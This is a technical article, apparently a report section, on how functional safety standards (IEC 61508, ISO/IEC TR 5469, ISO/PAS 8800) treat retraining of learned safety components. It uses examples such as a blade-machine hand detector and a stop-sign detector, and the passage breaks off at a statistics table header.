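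*ContinualDrive* tested two further techniques together with adapters, which are small trainable layers added to a frozen network. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier groups into each update, and gradient projection removes the part of a weight change that would most disturb earlier data. With adapters alone, Diffusion Planner lost 28 of its 48 passes. Adding replay reduced the loss to 1 but increased the number of training examples processed by about 19 percent. Replay gave no protection when the damaging group came first, because no examples had been stored yet. PlanTF with replay still lost 9 of its 32 passes. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, every updated planner from the main runs, including those with replay or projection, scored below the one it would replace.

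### Why a lower flip rate is not evidence of safety

Releasing the old model again would give a negative flip rate (NFR) of zero but leave all its faults in place. If a model was retrained to detect hands in dark gloves, the NFR does not show whether it now detects them, and heavy distillation from the old model may preserve the old model's failure to do so.

The rate also counts every flip equally. Suppose distillation halves the flips in the earlier example from 120 to 60, but all 60 are gloved hands that the network now misses. It then detects 225 of the 300, or 75 percent, far below the 95 percent before the update. Another version with 200 flips, all of them needless stops, might be safer, at least until operators start bypassing it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that single metrics discard information and can obscure safety issues, and suggests separate metrics for safety-related misclassifications.

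Counting flips on a test set misses those on other inputs, which are hard to predict. Yan and colleagues found that images whose predictions flipped tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but so did many images whose predictions had not. The count also leaves out inputs that the new model still gets right but with less margin. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for one such loss, in which the old model withstood small, deliberate disturbances to the input but the new one does not.

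Finally, a component can improve on its own test while the system gets worse. In *ContinualDrive*, retraining brought PlanTF's paths closer to those of recorded human drivers in 6 of 12 runs. In simulation, where each decision affects what the car meets next, all 12 updated versions scored below the original, although not every drop was statistically clear. A release check based only on path error would have approved the six versions whose paths had improved.

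Li and colleagues recommend judging the new version by its results in simulated driving, and reporting how many scenarios the old version passed and the new one fails, alongside how many scenario results change by chance between two training runs. For the blade machine, developers could repeat the stopping tests on the whole machine and count missed hands separately for each glove colour and lighting condition, if each group has enough images to reveal a drop in detection.

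## What ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows for learned components

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults, not as a way to build a safety function. Table A.2 of Part 3, which covers software architecture, lists AI fault correction as entry 5 and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, as entry 6. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that both are graded NR (not recommended) from SIL 2 to SIL 4. *AI at work* (2021) notes that at SIL 1 the table neither recommends AI fault correction nor advises against it. A developer who wants to use an NR technique has to justify it to the assessor.

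Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, read the AI entry narrowly. Part 7 of the standard describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance. A camera network that stops the blade when it detects a hand does none of this, because it is a feature of the control system rather than a reaction to a fault in it. On their reading, the entry therefore does not rule it out. The wording supports them, but this means the 2010 edition neither forbids the camera network nor explains how to assess it.

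ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses part of this gap. According to *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), the drafting group worked with the team that maintains IEC 61508. Annex A goes through the tables of Part 3 entry by entry, and in the Bureau of Indian Standards text it lists AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration as under review for future editions. It also classes a robot adjusting its own weights during operation as dynamic reconfiguration, but describes regular updates as "process managed". If this distinction holds, the NR grade affects online learning but not retraining.

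### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which depends on the AI's role in relation to a safety function. The definitions below come from TR 5469, and the examples apply them to the blade machine.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera network that stops the blade when it detects a hand |
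| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that checks the camera for dirt and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes the code for the stop logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that helps engineers draft a function that only displays the blade's speed |
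| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that schedules cleaning, and so changes how often operators open the cover |
| D | Outside the safety function, and isolated so that it cannot affect it | A network on a separate computer that counts finished products |

The usage level can be a matter of judgement. If technicians clean the camera only when the dirt detector alerts them, the detector becomes more important to safety, and TR 5469 notes that the evaluation of a diagnostic function can change with its role. Retraining a model does not by itself change its usage level, though the level can change if the retrained model is given a new role.

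The technology class depends on how far known methods can assure the AI.

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. This includes simple models with parameters that engineers set by hand, and some learned models whose parameters they can analyse and verify afterwards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that give the necessary assurance. TR 5469 places a warehouse robot's neural network, which estimates distances from camera images, in this class.
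- **Class III:** Nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. TR 5469 gives no worked example, but a general-purpose chatbot that watches a video feed and decides when to stop the blade would be a plausible one.

The toy hand detector with two weights might qualify for Class I. After a retrain, an engineer could read the new weights and calculate exactly which combinations of darkness and edges the model would miss. The engineer would have to repeat this analysis after every retrain, and it is impractical for a network with millions of weights.

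One component can contain elements of several classes. The C++ libraries that run a deep network can be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III. If retraining changes only the weights, the evidence that the libraries calculate correctly still holds, provided that the new network uses only operations that the earlier checks covered.

### Why online learning is limited to level D

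TR 5469 combines the two classifications in Table 1, which it presents as an example. The version below merges rows with the same content and moves the footnotes on learning into a column.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Risk reduction concepts of existing standards can apply | Appropriate set of requirements | No known methods that reduce risk sufficiently | Offline only, during development |
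| D | Risk reduction concepts of existing standards can apply | Same as Class I | Same as Class I | Online learning possible |

According to another footnote, developers establish Class II's "appropriate set of requirements" for each usage level from existing standards and the literature review that makes up Clauses 8 to 11. Two manufacturers could therefore arrive at different sets for similar networks, and each would have to persuade its own assessor.

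According to the introduction to TR 5469, the main reason for restricting online learning is that a model that keeps improving itself gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Learning in operation can also involve trying actions to see what happens, which is dangerous if the system controls a hazardous process.

Clause 8.2 is less strict than the table. It calls for very careful consideration before using self-adapting systems at levels A to C, which suggests that such use is possible. A supplier might cite it in favour of online learning at level A1. But the footnote is more specific, and the clause says these systems are difficult to validate but does not explain how to validate them.

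TR 5469 discusses retraining as a normal response to drift. The more sensible reading of "during development" is therefore that retraining after a product's release reopens development, not that it is forbidden.

The restriction excludes some systems that have already flown. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes NASA experiments in the early 2000s with a modified F-15, whose adaptive neural network was meant to let pilots fly normally after losing some control surfaces. Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not fit such controllers, in which the AI itself issues the commands, because the document assumes an AI model that stores knowledge and an ordinary algorithm that queries it.

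The passages that Ladkin quotes differ from the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. The adopted text describes a model and its parameters, which fits a neural controller fairly well. Ladkin's conclusion that TR 5469 does not adequately cover adaptive controllers still holds, but for a simpler reason. A flight controller that affects safety would be at level A1, where Table 1 does not allow online learning.

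### The three stages and the camera network in Annex B

For Class II components, TR 5469 provides a three-stage realisation principle for working out what to check. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts (which includes training), and processing inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers choose desired properties, break these down into topics, find methods that address each topic, and set acceptance criteria. They must then show, in an overall argument, that these criteria fit a general standard of acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

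Annex B applies this to a car with two layers. The mission layer perceives the surroundings, plans a route and steers, while the protection layer decides when to brake or make a protective stop. The example covers only the camera, the deep network that processes its images, and the network's monitors. It leaves out the radar, the lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) and the software that combines the sensors' results. The network is at level A1 because it is part of a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.

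| Property | Question about the network | Stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifiability | How can developers specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image? | Training, output |
| Interpretability | How can they gain insight into the design? | Output |
| Generalisation | Can the network interpolate between its training examples? | Output |
| Domain shift | Do the inputs still resemble the training data? | Training, output |
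| Robustness | Can small disturbances change the output? | Data, output |
| Diversity | What counts as diversity in deep learning, and how much is enough? | Data, training, output |
| Confidence | How should developers treat the network's confidence levels? | Output |

All seven properties apply at the output stage, where the trained model runs. Retraining the model therefore reopens every question in the table, even if the developers use the same data and labels.

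Annex B puts the network in Class II on the grounds that methods exist for these properties. However, of the twelve combinations of property and stage in the table, it works through only specifiability during training. Developers specify the amount and type of data, such as road types and weather, and how to label it. In one example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, and a third person also marks a random 10 percent of the images. The annex suggests measures such as data set coverage and labelling quality but sets no pass marks for them.

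A manufacturer cannot show that its own camera network is in Class II by citing Annex B alone. It also has to find adequate methods for the other eleven combinations. The annex's second example, the warehouse robot, has the same limitation but is more relevant to retraining. To judge when verification is complete, developers consider how often to repeat it and how often to refresh the test data.

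### Following a retrain through the report

Suppose a manufacturer trained the Annex B network only on daytime images, as in the annex's example data set. In autumn, field reports show that it misses more pedestrians at dusk.

TR 5469 counts seasonal changes as data drift and lists several methods for detecting drift. Some track the model's error rate, which requires correct answers that a car on the road seldom has. If developers respond to drift by updating the model, someone has to decide when it is safe to install the new one, and the system must detect a failed update. Where retraining is not feasible, developers can build a model that estimates a correction from features of the input, for example to compensate for poor light.

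When the manufacturer decides to add dusk and night images and retrain, it should already have a procedure for this from the start of the design. Annex A reinterprets the modification table of IEC 61508, and the entry for impact analysis calls for planning for every foreseeable event that could lead to a change. These events include planned continuous changes, detected anomalies and the "aging of demands", which presumably means requirements going out of date. The safety plan covers them in advance, for instance by defining a "model change protocol" and the actions to take when one of these events occurs.

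TR 5469 does not specify the contents of the protocol. For the camera network, the protocol might set the miss rate at dusk that triggers retraining, permit new images but no change to the network's architecture, list the tests and pass marks, and name the people who can approve or withdraw a release. Some regulators accept a similar plan in advance, but a protocol under TR 5469 does not have that legal effect.

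The impact analysis also considers whether the network suits its operating context. Night driving was not part of the original data specification, so the developers repeat the hazard analysis and add hazards such as headlight glare and unlit cyclists. TR 5469 then gives four criteria for the data:

- Every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis has corresponding data.
- The test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
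- There are enough test data for each situation, and they are diverse enough.
- The results stay stable under the variations that developers expect in the inputs.

The old test set fails the first criterion because it has no unlit cyclists. The simulator may also need further validation. If the developers had excluded night driving from the operating domain, they would not have validated the simulated camera in low light, and they must do so before relying on simulated night tests.

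Some evidence about the development process can remain valid after retraining. If the manufacturer labels the new images the same way as the old ones, much of its case for the labelling policy still applies, although people may disagree more often about dark images. An earlier analysis of how the training process could introduce bias may also remain useful. TR 5469 recommends keeping the data under configuration control, including records of their origin and quality, and compares this with the way ISO 26262 treats calibration data. The manufacturer can use those records to establish what changed between two versions.

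This evidence is limited because well-designed data do not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. TR 5469 warns that both systematic and random errors can occur during training. The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, in which copies of a network differed only in random seed, illustrate the problem.

The new network then needs testing. TR 5469 allows developers to adapt the lifecycle to incremental development and to use regression validation for "iterative learning cycles". It does not explain how to select the tests. Developers may be able to skip some tests of the brakes or the steering, but they cannot skip tests of the network, because retraining may have changed all of it.

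Developers might instead use a form of back-to-back testing, running the old and new networks on the same images and investigating every disagreement. They can find negative flips this way without first labeling all the images. But TR 5469 cautions that back-to-back testing is unlikely to satisfy the first two data criteria if the versions come from the same source of training data. If neither network was trained on images of unlit cyclists, both may miss one, and the comparison will show no disagreement.

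*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) connects these steps in a loop for process plants. Operators monitor the AI's inputs and outputs and decide whether it needs retraining, then return to training or to an earlier lifecycle phase. The presentation notes that existing functional safety standards do not cover these extra phases. It also adds an offline updating component to TR 5469's system architecture. A human supervisor controls this component, which supplies a retrained and reverified model to replace the old one.

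### Applying Annex A to a deep network

The model change protocol comes from Annex A, which a note at its start limits to Class I elements. The note directs readers to Annex B for Class II. On a literal reading, the protocol applies to the libraries that run the camera network but not to the network itself. The examples in Annex B do not include a modification.

The annex does not keep strictly to this limit. Its tables discuss pedestrian detection, voting among several deep networks, and the robot that adjusts its own weights. Planned continuous changes are also more typical of trained models than of certified libraries. The drafters probably had learned models in mind, but an assessor may want a stronger justification than the drafters' likely intent.

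The main text of TR 5469 provides one. Clause 9 explicitly covers Class II at usage levels A1 to C and includes advice to plan update procedures from the earliest design stages. A model change protocol is one way to follow that advice. Under Clause 6, developers of Class II components are also expected to follow existing standards where these apply and use complementary methods for the rest.

This reasoning justifies using the organisational parts of Annex A for a Class II network, because developers can define triggers, approve changes, control versions and keep records without knowing how the network reaches its decisions. It does not justify using an impact analysis to reduce testing, because the analysis cannot identify any part of the network that the retrain left unaffected. For Class III, a protocol can keep changes orderly, but it cannot supply the missing methods for showing that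 any version is safe.

Braband and Schäbe instead treat the network's errors statistically. If the hardware of a SIL 2 function in continuous use accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the permitted 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the network's errors must stay below 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The assessor also examines the type of model, whether the data are representative, and how well the model fits them. After a retrain with the same architecture, developers could keep the analysis of the model type but would have to review the data and estimate the error rate again.

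TR 5469 includes a similar method and suggests considering its results in the justification for Class II and Class III. The method assumes that the test data are sufficiently similar to the inputs in operation, and drift undermines that assumption. Ladkin also notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial. It would also be hard to rely on field experience instead. Braband and Schäbe cite minimums of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. If each retrain resets the count, 1,000 machines with quarterly updates would never reach the SIL 1 minimum.

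Although TR 5469 is not binding, manufacturers may find it hard to ignore. Ladkin points out that courts treat IEC documents as evidence of professional practice, whether or not they contain requirements. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to treat technical reports and specifications as requirements in practice, and recommend that developers agree on the relevant subset for each product.

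### ISO/IEC TS 22440 and the third edition of IEC 61508

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, started as a single document. That project ended on 6 May 2024, and Part 1 entered the work programme as a new project the same day. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 the guidance, and Part 3 examples of application. According to the catalogue entry for Part 3, comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, so the draft still had approval stages to pass at that point.

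According to ISO/IEC, the series applies to all types of AI and includes specific details on machine learning. The scope of Part 1, as given in the DIN entry, is slightly wider than that of TR 5469 because it covers using AI to verify safety functions as well as to design and develop them. It would probably include an AI tool that selects regression tests after a retrain, but it does not mention retraining or modification. If the final text requires a model change protocol for Class II, assessors will be able to refuse a certificate when the protocol is missing.

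The third edition of IEC 61508 will include the technology classes. The draft scope of Part 1 covers Class I software, and covers Class II software when the standard is used with the additional requirements in TS 22440. It gives no route for Class III software, although a note allows SILs to apply to the hardware that runs any of the three classes. A manufacturer could therefore run a Class III model on a SIL-rated processor, and a buyer might mistake the processor's rating for an assessment of the model.

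The draft scope of Part 3, the software part, is harder to interpret. It covers Class I, then lists Classes II and III after a semicolon without making clear whether Part 3 applies to them too. Part 3 reached the final draft stage on 1 June 2026, according to a catalogue entry for IEC, and the published wording may settle the question. If the third edition appears in early 2027 as expected and TS 22440 is late, the route for Class II will depend on an unfinished document.

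The third edition appears to extend the existing procedure for retraining rather than replace it. The draft of Part 3 that IEC circulated for voting in 2025 keeps clause 7.8 on software modification. It also has a mandatory annex on confidence in offline support tools, which covers planning, classification and user documentation. Training frameworks would presumably count as such tools, so a manufacturer that upgrades its framework between retrains would have to assess the new tool version as well as the new weights. TR 5469 notes that certified tools are hard to obtain for training because developers typically use off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow.

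## How ISO/PAS 8800 handles retraining in road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 already sets requirements for learned components in production vehicles, so carmakers do not have to wait for TS 22440. ISO's table of contents lists subclause 14.8.3 as "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". It begins on page 105 and the next subclause begins on page 106, so it fills less than two of the document's 172 pages. Most of the requirements for work after a retrain must therefore come from the rules that apply to every version of a model, which cover its requirements, data, tests and assurance argument.

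### Extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Manufacturers adapt ISO 26262 to address malfunctions. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a blog post by UL, which sells consulting on the subject, lists Parts 4, 6 and 8 as the ones to adapt. Part 8 contains the change management clause for ordinary automotive software, so retraining presumably begins with the same written request and impact analysis as any other change.

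To address insufficient performance, manufacturers extend ISO 21448, using a causal model that traces an unsafe output to its root cause. In UL's example, the training data lacks one kind of animal because the specification was incomplete. When the car later meets that animal, the network fails to recognise it, and a collision may follow even though no part has malfunctioned. Retraining with photographs of the animal would fix this gap, but the specification would still be incomplete, and other animals might also be missing from the data.

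ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, because ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) presents a case study of another example, a battery charge estimator that needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors.

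ISO/PAS 8800 relies on a project-specific assurance argument instead of a fixed list of methods, partly because components such as a charge estimator and a pedestrian detector need different data, tests and safeguards. After retraining a model, a manufacturer has to work out from its own argument which claims depend on the old weights.

The argument also depends on targets set outside ISO/PAS 8800, which does not cover vehicle-level hazard and risk analysis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the document for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. If those error rates are wrong, every retrained version can pass its tests and still be unsafe.

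### The AI safety lifecycle

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reproduce the document's lifecycle with its clause numbers. It starts with the "encompassing system", meaning the vehicle system around the AI. The engineers responsible for that system pass safety requirements down to the AI developers, who then do the following:

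1. Refine the requirements into ones they can test (Clause 9).
2. Choose the technology and architecture (Clause 10) and prepare the data (Clause 11).
3. Verify and validate the AI system (Clause 12) and analyse how its errors could arise (Clause 13).
4. Evaluate the assurance argument (Clause 8), which they have been building throughout.
5. Hand the AI system over for integration into the vehicle, and keep it safe in operation until decommissioning (Clause 14).

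Clause 15, on confidence in training frameworks and other tools, applies throughout. Each of these clauses ends with a list of work products, the documents and other outputs that serve as evidence. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 normative requirements, and a manufacturer must meet all of them to claim conformity.

The lifecycle also has several decision points, where developers check whether the tests show that the AI system meets its requirements, whether the argument is valid, and, once the car is on the road, whether the safety requirements themselves are still valid. If the argument is invalid at any point, the developers re-evaluate the requirements. This resembles the IEC 61508 rule of returning to the earliest phase that a change affects, except that here a change in the outside world can trigger the process even if the software stays the same.

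### The clauses that deal with change

Subclause 7.5 covers iterative development. Developers train a model many times before its first release, so retraining it later in one sense repeats the same process. By then, however, thousands of cars may be running the previous version, and the manufacturer has to decide how they should operate until the retrained model replaces it.

Field experience can change both the data and the requirements. Clause 11 requires manufacturers to define a dataset lifecycle that accounts for insufficiencies observed after deployment. The lifecycle must include maintenance (11.4.9) and safety analysis, so an engineer who receives photographs of missed signs should not simply add them to the training data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using insufficiencies found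 in operation when deriving the safety requirements.

Subclause 14.5 covers "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the assurance argument. The argument can become invalid even if the model is not retrained, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites subclause 8.4 e) on operating conditions that might invalidate it. For example, a city might replace its painted speed limit signs with illuminated ones that appear in none of the network's training or test images. The weights and test results would stay the same, but the claim that the test images represent the road would be false. The paper also notes that ISO 21448 already requires manufacturers to set up ways to update a vehicle so that its risk stays acceptable in the field.

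To notice such a change, a manufacturer needs field data, which 14.7 covers. AI outside the car may help collect and sort this data. ISO says such field monitoring can affect vehicle safety indirectly, but the document doesn't cover the development of AI outside the vehicle. This gap matters for retraining because if the model that selects images for the next training set fails to detect the same signs as the model in the car, developers may never see those signs.

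Subclause 14.8 covers field risk evaluation (14.8.1), then countermeasures (14.8.2), then retraining (14.8.3). Retraining can take months, so a manufacturer may need a faster countermeasure first, such as switching off a feature at night. One objective of the design phase is to choose architectural measures for problems that appear after deployment, which should make such countermeasures easier to apply. Re-approval under this voluntary specification does not replace vehicle type approval, which has separate legal rules for software updates.

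ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, applies the same approach to vehicles that do not rely on a driver as the fallback. ISO describes the specification's Annex B as an application of ISO/PAS 8800. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the specification treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. Retraining a network would then change a component, so its documents and validation would need renewing, and no driver would be ready to correct an error that the validation missed.

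### The stop sign example

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example by a safety researcher at the University of York. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a network that finds traffic signs in camera images for an autonomous vehicle. The analysis starts from the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. From this, the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the vehicle's braking distance, the engineers derive three requirements:

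- **SR1:** The network correctly detects and locates stop signs on the planned path in 95 percent of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the network does not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** The detected position is within 1.2 metres of the true position.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, so a camera taking 30 frames a second would photograph the sign about 170 times. If the network missed 5 percent of those frames at random, the decision software would still receive more than 160 detections. But a network could also reach a 95 percent detection rate by detecting nineteen out of twenty stop signs in every frame and missing the twentieth completely. Since retraining can change which signs a network misses, developers should count missed signs as well as missed frames.

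SR2 can be read in two ways. It may forbid false detections in which the network's confidence is above 99 percent, so one at 98 percent would be acceptable. Or it may mean that more than 99 percent of the frames without a sign must be free of false detections. At 30 frames a second, a 1 percent error rate would produce a false detection about every three seconds, and the decision software would have to ignore isolated ones. The manufacturer needs to decide which reading applies before comparing an old network with a new one, because retraining can shift a network's confidence levels even when its answers stay the same.

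For testing, Hawkins combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision (mAP), which reflects missed signs, false detections and the placement of the box around each sign. The score must be at least 0.90 and must not fall below that across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

The developers use about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and remove signs that do not exist in the UK. They train many candidate networks, starting from the weights of a network for an autonomous truck, and select one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team create a separate verification dataset. In one test with artificial haze, the selected network's mean average precision (mAP) stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

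### Retraining the detector with night images

Hawkins covers one pass through the lifecycle and stops before the operation phase. Suppose the car then goes into service, field reports show that it misses stop signs at night, and the manufacturer retrains the network with night images added.

The input space definition, which describes the conditions and images the system must handle, comes first. Its range for ambient light already includes "dark", so night driving may not be a new condition. But the example gives no light level, and "dark" could mean a lit street at dusk or a country lane at midnight. The software that prepares images for the network may also reject those that are too dark, which can put the vehicle into a safe state. If it rejects most night images, a better network will not help because it will never receive them. Changing the rejection threshold would alter when the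 vehicle enters the safe state, so the vehicle engineers would have to analyse that too.

The table below applies the same reasoning to the other work products.

| Work product | After the retrain | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input space definition | Check | "Dark" needs a measurable limit that agrees with the rejection threshold |
| Safety requirements SR1 to SR3 | Keep, but check the assumptions | Braking distance is the same at night, but different objects may resemble a stop sign |
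| Requirement for an mAP of 0.90 | Check | The same score can come from a different mix of errors |
| Daytime images and labels | Keep | They do not depend on the network |
| Evidence that the whole dataset is adequate | Redo for night images, check the balance overall | The new images change the proportions of signs and conditions |
| Test results, including daytime results | Redo | They describe the old network |
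| Known insufficiencies | Redo | The new network may fail in different conditions |
| Assurance argument | Keep the structure, check the reasoning, replace evidence about the old network | Many claims can keep their wording but lose their support |

The mAP requirement needs checking because it stands in for SR1, SR2 and SR3. A new network might place its boxes more accurately but miss more signs, and still score 0.90. Hawkins requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three requirements, but this justification may depend on how the first network's errors were distributed. Measuring all three directly on the new network, separately for day and night, would be safer. If a tenth of the test frames were from night driving, a network could reach the 95 percent in SR1 by detecting signs in 97 percent of daytime frames and only 77 percent of night frames.

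Collecting the night images may be the largest task. The listed conditions can be combined in 1,728 ways, 576 of them dark. Hawkins requires samples for every viable combination and wants them to cover all classes of sign. One image of each of the 43 classes in each dark combination would total 24,768 images, nearly half the size of the original dataset, although some combinations will not be viable.

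Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps, as they do for heavy rain in the example. But simply darkening a daytime photograph would not reproduce the way road signs reflect headlights back toward the car, which can make a sign the brightest object in view at night. The developers also collected their images with a different camera from the one on the vehicle. Hawkins accepts this because the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution, but that comparison should be rechecked for night driving, since cameras that are comparable in daylight may produce different amounts of noise in the dark.

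Independent staff then have to create night images for verification. The original verification dataset already included some difficult low-light images, such as obscured signs in fog. Before retraining, the manufacturer should find out why the first round of verification did not reveal the problem. The images may have been too few or too artificial. If so, verifying the new network with similar images would repeat the mistake.

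Developers must also repeat all the daytime tests, because the night images may have caused negative flips in daylight. An old haze test result can become dangerous if it stays in use. Developers must report the conditions in which the AI system falls short of its requirements, so that the vehicle engineers can compensate. Suppose the vehicle engineers disabled the function in haze above 0.5 because the first network failed there. If the retrained network fails at 0.4, the unchanged vehicle software will still use it at that level. Developers therefore have to send the vehicle engineers an updated list of known insufficiencies with every new version.

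Hawkins builds the assurance argument from five fragments. After the retrain, the first two, on the safety requirements and their translation into mAP, mostly need checking. The third, on data, needs new evidence for the night images. The fourth covers the choice and training of the network. The reasons for using this type of network may still hold, but the manufacturer has to select a new candidate and justify that choice. The fifth, on verification, needs new results throughout. The vehicle engineers then have to validate the retrained network as part of the whole system.

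### How companies apply the document

For the Chalmers thesis, carried out with IBM, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed twelve people in the industry, mainly safety engineers and researchers. They then asked six others to evaluate two diagrams meant to help companies use ISO/PAS 8800. Eight of the interviewees and three of the evaluators worked in Sweden.

Some participants knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies had no formal framework for conforming to it. No law requires conformity, and a company that invests in it now will have to adapt when the requirements change. One participant called the standards and the technology a "chicken and egg thing", since each depends on the other to mature.

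Frequent releases make conformity harder because the safety standards are written for development in sequential phases, with documents at each step. Developers often use continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), in which automated tools build, test and prepare each small software change for release. An industry researcher told the interviewers, "You can't really comply safety case for these thousands of updates", but added that auditors are usually reasonable and accept evidence that a company is doing some of the work. According to another source cited in the thesis, updating a safety case for a single bug fix can take more than two weeks. At that rate, a team handling one update at a time would complete fewer than 26 a year, and a retrain usually affects more evidence than a bug fix does.

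The second round of interviews suggests where companies could save time. Participants accepted a high degree of AI automation in data work and verification, the two areas where a retrain creates the most repeated work. They accepted less in validation and the assurance argument, and least in deriving requirements. They still wanted people involved in every area, mainly because a person or company has to be accountable for the result. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld also recommend fixed conformity checkpoints within short development cycles, which would at least keep paperwork from piling up until the end.

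These findings offer little direct evidence about retraining in service. The second round covered five clauses but not Clause 14, which deals with operation. Participants had so little experience with ISO/PAS 8800 that much of the evidence concerns ISO 26262 instead. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not observe development or audit safety documents.

Earlier studies reviewed in the thesis describe similar difficulties but do not address ISO/PAS 8800. Nouri and colleagues (2022) interviewed automotive experts, who described impact analysis, hazard analysis, safety arguments, and verification and validation as slow and expensive. Sandgren and Antinyan developed a method at Volvo Cars that combines automated checks with workshops to let engineers repeat a software safety analysis within short development cycles, but the method still requires much manual work. In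 a 2021 survey of assurance methods for machine learning, Ashmore and colleagues found that deployment was the least mature stage and identified continuously updating deployed models as an open problem.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for large language models in vehicles, and examines what model providers and vehicle safety engineers owe each other. This question becomes pressing when the provider retrains the model, because a carmaker that only buys access to it may have no datasets or development log to update, and so would be unable to produce most of the work products in the stop sign example.

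### The revision

ISO has already marked the 2024 document for revision. ISO's *New work items* (2026) records that two new parts were proposed on 10 February 2026 as publicly available specifications. On 7 October, ISO registered both as projects for full International Standards instead. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain the lifecycle and the requirements that apply to any AI technology, and later parts will add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. The rules on retraining could therefore be split between Part 2 and a later part.

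Both projects are at an early stage. ISO allowed 36 months for most of the new standards on its February list. On that schedule, the two parts would appear in October 2029, a little over a year before the current document reaches its six-year limit.

Work began on two supporting technical reports on 2 June 2026. DIN lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). They could help manufacturers choose tests and pass marks for a retrained model, but as technical reports they will not set requirements.

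## How much test evidence survives an update

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each manufacturer to justify how much testing a retrained model needs. Statistics gives a starting point for the simplest case, where a component passes every test and the manufacturer wants to know how low a failure rate this demonstrates.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the blade machine's camera network fails on a fraction p of demands, where a demand is a hand approaching the moving blade. If demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A network with p = 0.001 has about a 37 percent chance of handling 1,000 demands without a failure, so 1,000 successes in a row are only weak evidence that p is below 0.001. Its chance of handling 2,995 demands without a failure is only 5 percent, so after that many successes in a row, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below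 0.001.

Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a function that works continuously and fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 percent at about t = 3/λ. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours.

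The 95 percent means that a network at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. To conclude that this particular network is probably below the limit, an assessor also needs a prior estimate of how good it was likely to be.

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 uses the same arithmetic for software that already exists. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its table, which gives these figures at 95 percent confidence:

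| SIL | Failure-free demands (low demand) | Failure-free hours (high or continuous demand) |
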